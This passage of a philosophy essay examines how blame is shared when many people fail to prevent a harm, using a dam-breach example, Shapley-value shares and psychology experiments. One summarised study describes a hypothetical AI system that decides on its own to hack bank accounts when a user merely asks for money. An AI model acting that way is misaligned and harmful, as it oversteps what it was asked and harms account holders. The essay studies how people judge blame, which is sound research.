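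This works well when one person refuses, but not when several do. Suppose that in version B, 21 residents refuse to go to the dam and can't be persuaded, while the other 29 would go if it could still be saved. Each of the 21 has a duty to go, because she would be the thirtieth worker. If one more resident refuses, only 28 are willing, and no refuser could save the dam by changing her mind alone. Taken at face value, Hindriks's conditions then imply that nobody has a duty to go, so the extra refusal means that the first 21 are no longer at fault.

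In *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, Torpman (2024) avoids this result by asking whether a person's choice belongs to a set of choices just large enough to produce the harm. Any 21 absences guarantee a breach, so each of the 22 contributes to it and can be to blame for it. But the same reasoning gives the 28 willing residents a reason to spend the night at a dam they know they can't save, just so that their absence isn't among the causes.

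A better solution is to excuse only people who would have come if enough others had. Holly Lawford-Smith and Collins, whom Hindriks cites, argue that people ought to signal their willingness to help on that condition. The 28 could have done so honestly, but the 22 would have had to lie. This also explains why Friedenberg and Halpern were right to ignore unwillingness when they scored the group. A resident's own refusal doesn't excuse her. Other people's refusal can, but only if she was ready to go, so if everyone refused, nobody has this excuse.

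### The odds of organising

Held allows that everyone in a random collection of people may be responsible for not trying to turn it into an organised group, even if nobody is responsible for failing to do what the group should have done. In the dam case, a resident might then be to blame for not ringing her neighbours but not for the loss of the town. How plausible this is depends on what her calls would have achieved.

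So far the example has assumed that a resident could only work on the dam. Suppose she can also telephone the other 49, and that in version B her calls would raise each neighbour's chance of coming from 20% to 60%. If she makes the calls and then goes herself, the dam holds if at least 29 of the others come, which has a probability of about 61%. Without the calls, that probability was about two in a billion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's individual formula uses the best option a person had, so it now gives her a score of about 0.61, before any deduction for cost, without treating the residents as a group. By not calling, she gave up a good chance of saving the town, so the graded view makes her heavily to blame for its loss, and it would be strange to blame her only for not calling.

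However, if her calls would raise each neighbour's chance of coming only to 40%, the probability that enough of them come is about 0.5%. Organising can therefore have little chance of success too, and on the graded view people are then excused from it just as readily. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that individuals have no duty to give up Sunday drives, because one car makes no difference to the climate, but that they should press their governments to ban such drives. Hindriks makes the related objection that one person's lobbying doesn't control what a government does either. Whether organising is more likely to succeed than contributing is an empirical question whose answer varies from case to case.

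In version A, a resident who persuades ten neighbours to join her lowers the probability of a breach by about 20 percentage points instead of 2. In version C, persuading ten neighbours would lower it by only 1.1 points, and persuading everybody would lower it by 5. Failing to recruit neighbours therefore adds much less to a resident's blame in version C than in the other two versions.

A person who tries to recruit others and fails is in a different position. Schmid imagines a passenger on the train who calls the police, asks the others for help and finds that they all avoid her eye. Schmid thinks she did nothing wrong, even though she was one of the passengers who together failed to act, and that the blame falls on those who refused. Blomberg and Petersson are less forgiving. In their example, Patrick tries to stop his fellow football supporters from wrecking a train carriage and even tries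 to restrain one of them, but the others ignore him or hold him back. They think Patrick is individually innocent, but that if he identifies with the other supporters, it can be fitting for him to feel guilty about what "we" did. He might well apologise to the railway on the supporters' behalf, but it is hard to see why he should deserve to feel guilty after doing everything anyone could reasonably expect of him.

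A resident who calls all 49 neighbours has likewise done her part as a recruiter, even if they all refuse. In version B she may then stay home, since one worker can't save the dam. In version A she still has a 2% chance of saving it alone, so the calls don't excuse her from going.

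## Whether blame is divided among the participants

If the fifty residents in version B are to blame as a group for the loss of the town, one might give each a fiftieth of the blame. That is far more than the two billionths a resident gets on the graded view, but still very little, and it would shrink if more people had known about the dam.

### Dividing the group's blame into shares

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame using the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to split the gains from cooperation. Imagine the participants joining the group one at a time in random order. Each newcomer raises the group's score by some amount, possibly zero, because a larger group could have done more to prevent the harm. Her share of the blame is the average amount she adds over all possible orders. With *n* participants, and v(S) as the score of a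 subgroup S, the formula is:

share of *j* = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without *j*)]

The sum runs over every subgroup S that includes *j*, and |S| is the number of people in S. The fraction is the probability that *j*'s arrival completes S.

The shares in the dam case are easy to calculate if we ignore costs. In version B, a subgroup scores 1 if it has at least 30 members and 0 otherwise, so a resident adds something only if she is the thirtieth to join. The chance of that is one in 50, so her share is 0.02. In version A, the first to join adds 0.02, the last adds about 0.007, and the average is about 0.013. In version C, each resident adds 0.001.

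| Version | The group's score | Each resident's share | Her individual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if she expects nobody else | about 0.64 | about 0.013 | 0.02 |
| B, if she thinks each of the others is 20% likely to come | about 1 | 0.02 | less than 0.000000002 |
| C, whatever she expects | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Her share in version B is about eleven million times her individual score because the Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of others from 0 to 49, as if she had no idea how many would come. So she can't reduce her share by expecting few of her neighbours to come.

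Friedenberg and Halpern chose this method, the Shapley value, because H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that it is the only one that meets three conditions. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the score of the whole group. *Symmetry* requires that renaming people changes nothing, so fifty residents in identical positions get identical shares. *Strong monotonicity* requires that if a person adds at least as much to every subgroup in one situation as in another, her share in the first is at least as large as in the second. Efficiency applies only to the whole group. For example, any 29 residents in version B score zero as a subgroup because they couldn't have saved the dam, but their shares add up to 0.58.

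Shares can be unequal when people's positions differ. In the example of the seven-member committee, each member who pressures the others incurs a cost of 100 and raises everybody's chance of voting yes by five percentage points. Suppose Ada, a member who votes no, thinks each of the other six is 60% likely to vote yes. She could also change her own vote, at a further cost of 2,000. Bella is in the same position, except that changing her vote would cost only 500. The committee's blame score is 0.39 on either woman's figures, but Ada's share is 0.073 and Bella's is 0.120. The table shows where the difference comes from, using an N of 5,000, the value that fits Friedenberg and Halpern's results.

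| Members already in the subgroup | Ada adds | Bella adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.073 | 0.120 |

A small subgroup can't apply much pressure, so its best plan is for Ada or Bella to change her vote, which is a smaller sacrifice for Bella. A large subgroup does better by applying pressure and leaving her vote unchanged, so the size of that sacrifice no longer matters. If pressure added only three points per member instead of five, the committee's score would fall to 0.317, but Ada's share would rise to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the others are hard to persuade. Even a member who votes yes gets a share of 0.022, since she could have pressed the others to join her.

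The Shapley value also gives sensible rankings when everyone scores zero on the graded view. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* describes Joe, who needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each. None pays, and he loses his home. No single payment would have covered the rent, so a friend who was sure the others wouldn't pay scores zero. The Shapley value gives a third of the blame to each friend who owed $500 and a sixth to each who owed $300. Bernstein, too, finds it intuitive that those who owed more are more responsible.

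### When one person would have been enough

Dividing blame can make each person's share too small. Suppose the dam has a relief gate, and any one of the fifty residents could save the town for certain by walking out and turning a wheel. A resident who knows that nobody else will go has an individual score of 1, the highest possible. The group's score is also 1, so by efficiency and symmetry her share is 0.02. If she had been the only person who knew about the dam, her share would have been 1. Dividing the blame therefore reduces hers by 98% because 49 other people also failed to act, even though she knew they wouldn't act and that the town depended on her.

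Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that talk of sharing responsibility wrongly suggests there is a fixed amount of it, so that each person's part shrinks as more people become responsible. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this mistake the "pie fallacy". In their view, how responsible somebody is for an outcome depends on facts about her, the outcome and the relation between them, such as what she did, what she could foresee and how much control she had. Other people can change those facts. If someone slips her a drug that makes her violent, she is less responsible for what she then does because she has lost control of herself. The same would be true if she had swallowed the drug by accident.

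If Zimmerman is right, we should reject the efficiency condition. All fifty residents could be fully to blame for not turning the wheel, because one resident's blame would not reduce another's.

There is no limit on how many people can deserve to feel guilty for the same harm. Costs and damages have a fixed total, so a victim who has lost $90,000 shouldn't collect $90,000 from each of three people. Economists have used the Shapley value to split the cost of shared facilities, and Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez that uses it to divide damages among several wrongdoers. Dividing blame may seem natural because we are used to dividing bills.

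Courts don't always divide damages among defendants. When defendants are *jointly and severally liable*, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, who must then try to recover part of it from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern deny that this makes each defendant fully blameworthy. They think it more reasonable to suppose that legal penalties also depend on other considerations, and that degrees of blame matter again when the defendant who paid seeks repayment from the others. That is plausible, but it means that a good method for dividing damages need not be a good method for measuring blame.

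Efficiency might also fail because the members' blame adds up to less than the group's. Friedenberg and Halpern mention David Cooper, who compares a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. Cooper concludes that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. This might be true of a disaster that grew out of many small and individually reasonable decisions, but it is hard to believe when fifty people all knew that a dam was failing and went to sleep.

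### More stones than necessary

An essay from Indiana University's philosophy department discusses a Shirley Jackson story in which a village of about 300 people draws lots and stones the loser to death. If each villager gets 1/300 of the blame, nobody is guilty of murder. Someone planning a murder could take advantage of this by waiting until his rival fell into a pit, then inviting a million people to drop in a grain of sand each, so that everyone would get only a millionth of the blame.

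The villagers have another excuse if half the stones would have been enough to kill the victim. The death is then *overdetermined*, and each villager can truthfully say that the victim would have died even without his stone. If that excuse worked, killers could avoid blame by recruiting one more helper than they needed. On the graded view, the excuse works, because a villager who is sure that the others will throw scores zero, like a member of the firing squad. Under the Shapley value, it fails, but he gets only 1/300 of the blame. Killers therefore can't escape blame altogether by recruiting an unnecessary helper, though they can still reduce their shares by recruiting a crowd.

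The essay concludes that every villager is fully responsible for the murder. A person who pushes somebody off a cliff relies on gravity, and a person who shoots somebody relies on the gun's mechanism, but nobody thinks this makes them less guilty. When two people kill somebody together, each relies on the other's contribution, and it is hard to see why relying on an accomplice should be different.

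This argument is convincing about the villagers, who all throw stones at the victim and rely on the others to do the same. The essay also applies it to climate change, where it is weaker. A motorist doesn't rely on other motorists to warm the planet, and would be glad if they stopped. The residents at the dam are more like the motorist, because each could get a night's sleep whether or not her neighbours stayed at home. The argument therefore gives no direct reason to think each resident is fully to blame for the loss of the town, but it does undermine the claim that she must be less to blame because so many others were involved.

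The number of people can still affect a person's blame by changing what she has reason to believe. Suppose a resident who could turn the wheel thinks that each of her 49 neighbours is 20% likely to go. The chance that none of them goes is 0.8⁴⁹, or about one in 56,000. If she stays in bed, the expected loss is about 0.018 of a life, compared with a thousand lives if she knows that nobody else will go. She may still have been wrong to take the risk, but she had good reason to think the town was safe. A resident in version B who makes the same forecast has no such excuse, because there it means the town is almost certainly doomed.

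### Whether people can cause a harm to different degrees

Someone who gives up the idea of a fixed total might still think that each resident is only slightly responsible, because each contributed only a little to causing the harm. This view relies on what Bernstein calls *Proportionality*, the principle that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much she actually contributed to causing it.

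Bernstein tests the principle with two cases in which two assassins shoot a man. In the first, either bullet is enough to kill him, while in the second he is so hardy that it takes both. If contributing means doing enough to kill the man, each assassin contributes more in the first case. But if it means that the outcome depends on what you do, each contributes more in the second, since either could have saved him by not firing. Bernstein finds both readings reasonable and sees no principled way to choose between them. To support the second reading, Bernstein imagines 100 assassins who all press buttons, any one of which launches a fatal missile. Many people feel that each assassin is less responsible because there are so many of them.

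The dam case raises the same puzzle. If any one resident could have turned the wheel, each absence was necessary for the loss of the town. If all fifty residents were needed, each absence was enough to cause the loss. Each resident's contribution is therefore larger in the first case if contribution is measured by necessity, and larger in the second if it is measured by sufficiency. The Shapley value gives every resident 0.02 in both cases. But if each resident knew that nobody else was coming, staying in bed was surely worse when she could have saved the town by herself. In version B, no single absence was necessary for the breach or enough to cause it, so a resident's contribution looks small on either measure.

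In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio asks whether one cause can contribute more than another, because the answer matters to the ethics of war. Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre defend the immunity of civilians on the ground that civilians typically contribute very little to an unjust war, which assumes that causal contributions can be larger or smaller. According to *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas 2022), Sartorio argues that we can measure a cause by how close it comes to being sufficient for the effect or to being necessary for it, and that the two measures can rank the same pair of cases in opposite orders. Sartorio has no clear intuition about which ranking is right, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

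Demirtas thinks this conclusion is premature. Utilitarians and Kantians also disagree about which acts are right, and hardly anyone infers that moral rightness is an illusion. In some cases, unequal contributions are hard to deny. If a tank needs ten gallons of water, and Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three, both contributions are necessary and neither is sufficient, but Suzy has contributed more.

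Even so, larger contributions may not deserve more praise or blame. Demirtas describes ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber. All ten are needed and all do everything they can, but one is a little stronger than the rest. She may have done more of the pushing, yet she doesn't seem to deserve more praise. Demirtas points out that her larger contribution would earn her more praise only if we accept Proportionality, which we can reject without denying that causation comes in degrees.

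Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, goes further and argues that the number of contributors has no bearing on how blameworthy each of them is. On this account, blame is a response to a moral affront, such as a person's disregard for someone else's life, and that disregard is no smaller when others join in. If responsibility shrank as contributors were added, each of Bernstein's 100 assassins would be slightly more responsible in a group of 99 and slightly less in a group of 101. Talbert allows that causal contributions may be divisible, and that they may help to decide who owes compensation, but holds that "grounds for blame are not divisible in this way."

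This is hard to reject as a claim about the degree of blame, and it fits the quality-of-will accounts. But Talbert's argument doesn't settle the scope of her blame, that is, how much of the loss she is to blame for.

### Taking part in what others do

Collins and de Haan compare three principles about the scope of each group member's blame. Under the *Portion Principle*, each member is to blame for a separate part of what the group is to blame for. The *Overlap Principle* lets these parts overlap, so that you and I can both be to blame for something you did. Under the *Full Scope Principle*, each member is to blame for the whole.

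The Portion Principle is hard to apply to a harm that has no parts. Joe's friends each withheld a sum of money, but none of them took away a third or a sixth of his home.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity Principle* is the best-known defence of full scope. According to Kutz, someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the others do and for the harm they do together, however little difference she made. She need only intend to do her part in what she sees as a joint project. A lookout at a bank robbery can say "we robbed the bank" even if the robbery would have gone just as well without him. But he isn't accountable for an act that no reasonable understanding of the plan would cover, such as another robber burning down a house on the way home. Kutz also allows participants to be accountable to different degrees.

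Kutz justifies the principle by saying that each participant's will is represented in what the group does. Collins and de Haan object that people's aims in a group rarely match closely enough for this to be true, and that intentions are only one aspect of a person's agency. Suppose one looter enters shops that others have already broken open, while another runs ahead shouting to people that they can take whatever they want. Kutz gives them the same scope because both intend to take part in the looting, even though the second also drew other people in.

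Kutz also holds people accountable for things they did not expect. In Collins and de Haan's example, three siblings set out to protect the youngest member of the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off. The eldest beats him up, which the others neither expected nor would have approved of. Since a beating is a foreseeable way of protecting a child, all three are accountable for it under Kutz's principle.

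Collins and de Haan propose that the scope of each member's blame should grow with how closely the members are connected. This depends on how far they share intentions, influence one another, and know about one another's intentions and influence. Each member's blame ranges from only her own contribution, when there are no such connections, to everything, when the connections are as strong as possible. Most groups fall somewhere between. Many employees of a large company, for instance, intend only to earn their pay, and some companies keep junior staff ignorant of the harm they are doing, so the scope of those employees' blame is small.

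A small scope is compatible with a high degree of blame, but Collins and de Haan argue that scope and degree are linked. Their example is Willing Willy, who goes along with whatever his group does because he wants to belong. In one case he helps to steal a wallet, and the thieves are so closely connected that he is to blame for the whole theft. In another he contributes to a genocide, but he is barely connected to the other contributors, so he is to blame only for his own contribution. It would be bizarre if he could be as blameworthy for the theft as for his part in the genocide. Collins and de Haan suggest that the harm the group does fixes a range of possible blame, and that facts about the person's agency determine where she falls within it. With invented numbers, the range might run from 1 to 20 for the theft and from 2,000 to 3,000 for the genocide.

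If the loss of a town has a similarly high range, a resident who is to blame for it at all deserves more blame than a thief, however small her chance of preventing it. The graded view has no such minimum, since her score can be as close to zero as her chance was. But the proposal also makes her blame depend heavily on luck. The residents of the next valley behaved the same way, but their dam held, so they are not in the high range. Collins and de Haan accept that luck affects the range, but Willy's case doesn't require this. He presumably knew whether he was helping with a theft or a genocide. If the range depends on the harm a person knew was at stake, we can still explain why his part in the genocide was worse, and the residents of both valleys fall within the same range.

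### People who merely fail to help

Kutz's principle applies to people who take part in a joint project. The residents had no such project, and none of them stayed in bed in order to contribute to the town's destruction, so they aren't complicit in Kutz's sense. They would have been complicit if they had met that evening and agreed that none of them would go, because each would have joined in a decision to abandon the town and made it easier for the others to do the same.

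The residents aren't excused because they didn't act together, since people can be to blame for a whole harm without being complicit in it. A resident who knew that she alone would go to the wheel could have prevented the entire loss, and she would be to blame for it even without accomplices. Sartorio's two workers at the chemical plant didn't act together either. Each read his magazine without knowing what the other would do, and Sartorio holds both responsible for the explosion.

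Sartorio contrasts them with a worker whose colleague has been replaced by a machine, which should press the other button automatically but jams. The worker still reads his magazine, and the plant still explodes. Sartorio treats him like the man who ignored a drowning child without knowing about the sharks. He is to blame for failing to try, but he is not responsible for the explosion. Sartorio thinks a mechanical fault can be moral luck for the worker, but not a colleague's wrongdoing.

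Sartorio holds that the worker is responsible for the explosion only if the other failure is a human one. One can accept this along with Zimmerman's claim that my responsibility doesn't depend on yours, by saying that the worker's responsibility depends on what his colleague was able to do, not on how much blame she deserves. The two cases differ in this respect, since the colleague could have pressed her button and the jammed machine couldn't. If she had fainted, the worker would presumably be in the same position as with the machine.

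Collins and de Haan's account can also apply to the residents in another way, because it counts influence that a person could reasonably have used but didn't. If a resident could have persuaded some of her neighbours to come, their absences fall within the scope of her blame as well as theirs. If her calls would have raised each neighbour's chance of coming from 20% to 60%, the scope of her blame includes a large part of what went wrong. If the telephone lines were down and she couldn't safely reach anybody, it includes only her own absence.

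Sartorio's workers had no time to contact each other, so on Collins and de Haan's account each would seem to be to blame only for not pressing his own button. Sartorio's verdict is more plausible, because both men knew what their buttons were for and could have pressed them. If each is to blame only for not pressing his own button, neither is to blame for the explosion, and each man's only excuse is that the other was also reading.

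## How people assign blame in experiments

Sartorio holds both workers at the chemical plant responsible for the explosion, although neither could have prevented it alone. Psychologists have asked whether other people judge such cases the same way, but their participants mostly judged players in simple games who tried and failed, rather than people who refused to prevent a disaster. Many also rated how responsible a player was for the result, not how much blame the player deserved. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* treats causal responsibility as only one component of blame, alongside what the person intended and foresaw.

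### Contributors who made no difference

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) starts from a formula that Halpern and Hana Chockler proposed in 2004. A person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other people who would have had to act differently before her own choice could decide the outcome. If a candidate wins a committee vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters was pivotal and gets 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have had to change before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter gets 1/6. In version B of the dam case, a resident's presence could have mattered only if 29 others had also come, so she gets 1/30, about nineteen million times her score on the graded view.

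Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people online to judge teams in an imaginary game show, in which each player had to click on a jumping dot enough times before time ran out. Some teams won if any one player succeeded, some won only if everyone did, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical Player A was to the team's chances. They then saw the results and rated how responsible A was for them, on a slider from 0 to 100.

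Ratings rose as A came closer to being pivotal. In one set of cases, the team couldn't win without A. The average rating was 48 when two teammates' results would have had to change before A's could matter, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 or 90 when A was pivotal. Participants therefore gave about half the maximum to a player who had made no difference. Ratings were also higher when A had looked more critical beforehand. In two cases where A was equally close to being pivotal, the average was 25 when any of three players could have done A's job and 66 when only A could.

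Lagnado and colleagues also calculated the chance, before play, that A's result would decide the outcome, assuming each teammate was equally likely to succeed or fail. This is the measure in the experiment closest to the individual chance that the graded view relies on, and it predicted the ratings worst of the four they tried, with a correlation of 0.59. The 1/(N + 1) formula did best, at 0.77, and combining it with how critical A looked raised the correlation to 0.90.

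A defender of the graded view can question the assumed odds, since nobody told the participants how often players succeed. If each of A's three teammates has a 50% chance of success, A has a one in eight chance of being pivotal, whether the team needs all four players to succeed or only one. But when all four failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed everyone. This makes sense on the graded view if they assumed that players usually succeed. With an 80% success rate, A's chance of being pivotal is 51% in a team that needs everyone and 0.8% in a team that needs only one success. However, no assumption about the odds explains the rise from 48 to 82. Only the teammates' performance differed between those cases, and the rules were the same, so A's chance beforehand was the same too.

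*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used a four-player team that needed C, D and either A or B to succeed. Participants blamed A more for failing when only C succeeded than when only B did. Three players failed in both cases, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among those who failed. B's success meant the team no longer needed A, whereas C's success brought the team closer to a result that depended on A.

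Blame can also depend on what a person knows. In two experiments in *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), players took turns. Participants gave the last player less blame or credit if the team had already won or lost before her turn, but they discounted how well or badly she played only if she knew the result was already settled. By that standard, a lucky guess about the neighbours doesn't excuse a resident in version B.

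### People whom others could have replaced

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied people who did contribute but were *replaceable*, meaning that someone else would have played their part in their absence. A village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. One of each helps, and the ship gets built. If the carpenter had refused, the village would have asked its other carpenters in turn, so the probability of finding a replacement is:

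1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first of the *n* other carpenters would have agreed, and so on. Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments with 100 participants each. In each experiment, half the participants judged craftspeople and half judged gears in a machine with spare gears.

In the first experiment, the number of possible replacements ranged from zero to three. The line that best fits the ratings gives a score of about 88 out of 100 for a craftsperson nobody could have replaced, and about 60 for one somebody would certainly have replaced. The second experiment also varied how busy the possible replacements were, and the corresponding drop was 13 points. The third varied how busy the craftsperson was too, and the drop was about 16 points. Of the 50 participants who judged craftspeople in each experiment, 18 in the first, 17 in the second and 10 in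 the third gave ratings that best fit a model that ignores replacements and counts only the actual contribution.

These results match the graded view in the direction of the effect but not in its size. In the second experiment, a craftsperson with four busy colleagues got an average rating of 69.5, and one with four free colleagues got 63.3. The model fits the ratings best if a busy colleague has a 25% chance of agreeing to help and a free one has a 75% chance. The chance that the ship depended on the craftsperson was then 0.75⁴, or about 32%, in the first case and 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, in the second. That chance was about 80 times smaller in the second case, while the rating was about 6 points lower.

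All these ships got built, so the ratings concern credit. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes earlier findings that people spread responsibility over more people for good outcomes than for bad ones, so the figures might be different for blame. Wu and Gerstenberg still expect blame to follow the same pattern. They suggest that a neighbour who promises to water Alice's plants and forgets would seem less responsible for the plants' death if her other neighbours would have forgotten too, but they didn't test this. Participants also rated gears in much the same way as craftspeople, although gears don't deserve praise, which is another reason for caution in applying the ratings to blame.

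### Different odds and different choices

Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev (2010), in *The Dice are Cast*, varied the probability of success and asked directly about blame. Three computer players each bought and rolled a die, and each received 10 pence if their total was above 10. The worst die cost 1 penny and gave the team a 33% chance of winning, the middle die cost 3 pence and gave it a 50% chance, and the best cost 5 pence and gave it a 68% chance. Eighty people watched 20 rounds and rated each player's blame for losses and credit for wins.

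After a loss, participants blamed players more for choosing a worse die and for rolling a lower number, which the players couldn't control. Each factor accounted for only about 3% of the variation in blame. Participants disagreed about which mattered more. Of the 45 who judged extra rounds designed to separate the two factors, 29 based blame mainly on the choice of die and 16 mainly on the roll.

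This result fits both the graded view and a quality-of-will account. A player who buys the worst die instead of the best lowers the team's chance of winning by 35 percentage points to save 4 pence, which suggests that the player doesn't care much about the team. A better test would offer each player only one die, always at the same price, and compare blame for refusing it when it would add 2 percentage points to the team's chance with blame for refusing it when it would add 35. The players would then differ as Ruth and Lena do: Ruth stayed in bed when she had a 2% chance of saving the dam, and Lena stayed in bed when she had a 90% chance.

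Evidence on harmful actions suggests that probability affects blame, though perhaps not much. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments, with 1,302 participants in total, that varied how strongly each step between an action and its outcome led to the next. Participants judged people more leniently when the links were weaker, mainly because the outcome was harder to foresee. But the effects were small once the researchers controlled for other differences that had affected earlier studies.

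The experiment closest to the dam case is in *Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down* (Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015). Fallen trees block the only road into a fishing village. Three fishermen who live far apart must each decide whether to fish or help clear the road, and if the road stays blocked, the village earns nothing. The men differ in strength, so the best plan may be for one strong man to clear the road while the others fish. Sixty participants each saw 21 of 63 situations and rated how much each man was to blame when the village did worse than it could have.

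Allen and colleagues predicted these ratings from how far a man had departed from what a sensible teammate would expect of him (a correlation of 0.85), or from how close he came to being pivotal (0.82). Using both gave a correlation of 0.91. Their measure of what to expect assumes that all three men want the best result for the village. It therefore makes no allowance for a fisherman who stayed away because he thought the others were selfish, or for a resident in version B who assumed that her neighbours wouldn't bother to come.

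Such a resident could also have telephoned her neighbours to find out. According to *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, people judging someone who didn't learn something consider how much effort learning it would have taken. If the effort was small compared with the benefit to others, they infer that the person didn't care much about them. This supports the earlier argument that a resident can't excuse herself with a forecast she could easily have checked.

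### Blame among users, developers and AI systems

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, compared judgments of cause and blame in the same cases. In their story, an AI system hacks bank accounts after a user asks it for money. The first of five studies had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each, all from Britain or the United States. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, how well it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely they would have been without that party.

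When the user asked only for money and the AI system chose to hack the banks, participants in the first study gave the AI system 78 for blame and the user 45. In the second study, some participants read that the user had told the AI system to hack the banks, and they gave the user 87 and the AI system 47. They thought the losses about equally likely without the user (24) and without the AI system (22), so the difference each party made can't explain the 40-point gap in blame, though the user's intention can. The gap in their ratings of cause was half as large, with 82 for the user and 62 for the AI system.

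Participants judged people and AI systems differently. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants gave the person a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that had made the same decision. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports that when both parties are human, people blame the one who carries out a harm more than the one who asks for it. But when an AI system carried out a user's explicit order, participants blamed the user more than the system. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI system as less free to refuse.

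Adding other parties to the story reduced the user's blame. In the fourth study, the AI system's developer had skipped the safety tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants gave the user lower ratings than in the second study, even though the user had now also left the AI system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. They gave the developer about the same ratings for cause and blame whether it had skipped the tests or had found the danger and released the system anyway. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI system was a single unit, even though the user had made the same request.

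Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to divide a fixed total. They may have committed the pie fallacy anyway. But they also thought the user was less able to foresee the losses when the AI system had two components (18 instead of 42), and it is reasonable to blame people less for what they couldn't foresee. Their mistake may instead have been to think that describing the AI system's parts changed what the user could foresee.

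### What the ratings can show about desert

Philosophers often support a principle by citing their judgment about a case, and experiments can test whether other people share that judgment. But even a unanimous judgment could be mistaken, and some of these judgments show signs of bias.

In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) gave 174 students a story about John, who is speeding home when he hits another car. Some read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present before his parents saw it, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. His reason for hurrying had no effect on the crash, but 79% of the students who read the cocaine version named him as its primary cause, compared with 49% of those who read the other. They seem to have seen him as more of a cause because they blamed him more.

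Some of the students may have taken "primary cause" to mean "the person most at fault", which would make the result less of an error. The effect also had limits. In another study, Alicke had 382 students read about a man who poisons his business partner. They rated several possible causes of the partner's death from 0 to 10, and Alicke compared the rating for the poisoning with the average for the others. The difference was 5.9 points larger when the partner would have lived without the poison than when he would have died anyway. It was only 0.8 points larger when the poisoning was deliberate than when it was accidental.

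Even a modest bias of this kind is a problem for arguments that infer how much blame somebody deserves from how much she contributed to a harm. People might see a resident who stayed at home to watch television as a bigger cause of the breach than one who stayed with a feverish child, although both absences had the same effect. Their judgment about the cause would then be partly a judgment about blame, so it couldn't be used to justify that blame. But this bias is unlikely to explain why participants held players responsible when they had made no difference, because those players had only failed to click on a dot fast enough, which gave participants no reason to be indignant.

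Knowing the outcome can affect judgments too. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which participants judged Jenny, who is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. Whether they thought she acted wrongly depended on what she believed and wanted, but how much they blamed her also depended on whether her partner got burned. People who accept moral luck may think blame should depend on the outcome in this way. Others may suspect *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more likely all along once we know it happened, which *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* considers as an explanation. Hindsight could increase or decrease blame for the residents, because after the dam has failed, the danger looks more obvious but the failure also looks harder to prevent.

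People don't always endorse their own judgments. Gerstenberg and colleagues mention a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in which knowing the outcome influenced how participants rated other people's decisions. When the researchers asked whether it should, most said no. Resolving that conflict requires an argument about whether outcomes should matter.

Slider ratings are also a problematic test of proportionality, because someone who moves the slider to 60 for one person and 30 for another may not think the first deserves exactly twice as much blame. So Wu and Gerstenberg's 6-point drop doesn't refute step 1 of the argument for the graded view, even if it is hard to reconcile with an eightyfold fall in the chance of making a difference. Asking how many hours of community service each person should do would give a better measure, since zero hours has a clear meaning and forty hours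 is twice twenty.

A defender of the graded view could accept all these findings and reply that most people are wrong about blame. But much of the support for step 1 came from similar judgments, such as the judgment that Rob is more to blame for exposing Anne to an 80% risk than to a 20% risk. Anyone who relies on that judgment needs a reason to trust it more than the judgment that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't have changed.

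## AI companies and the argument from marginal risk

Several companies are building AI systems that their leaders say might cause a catastrophe. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". Häggström (2025) recalls in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023.

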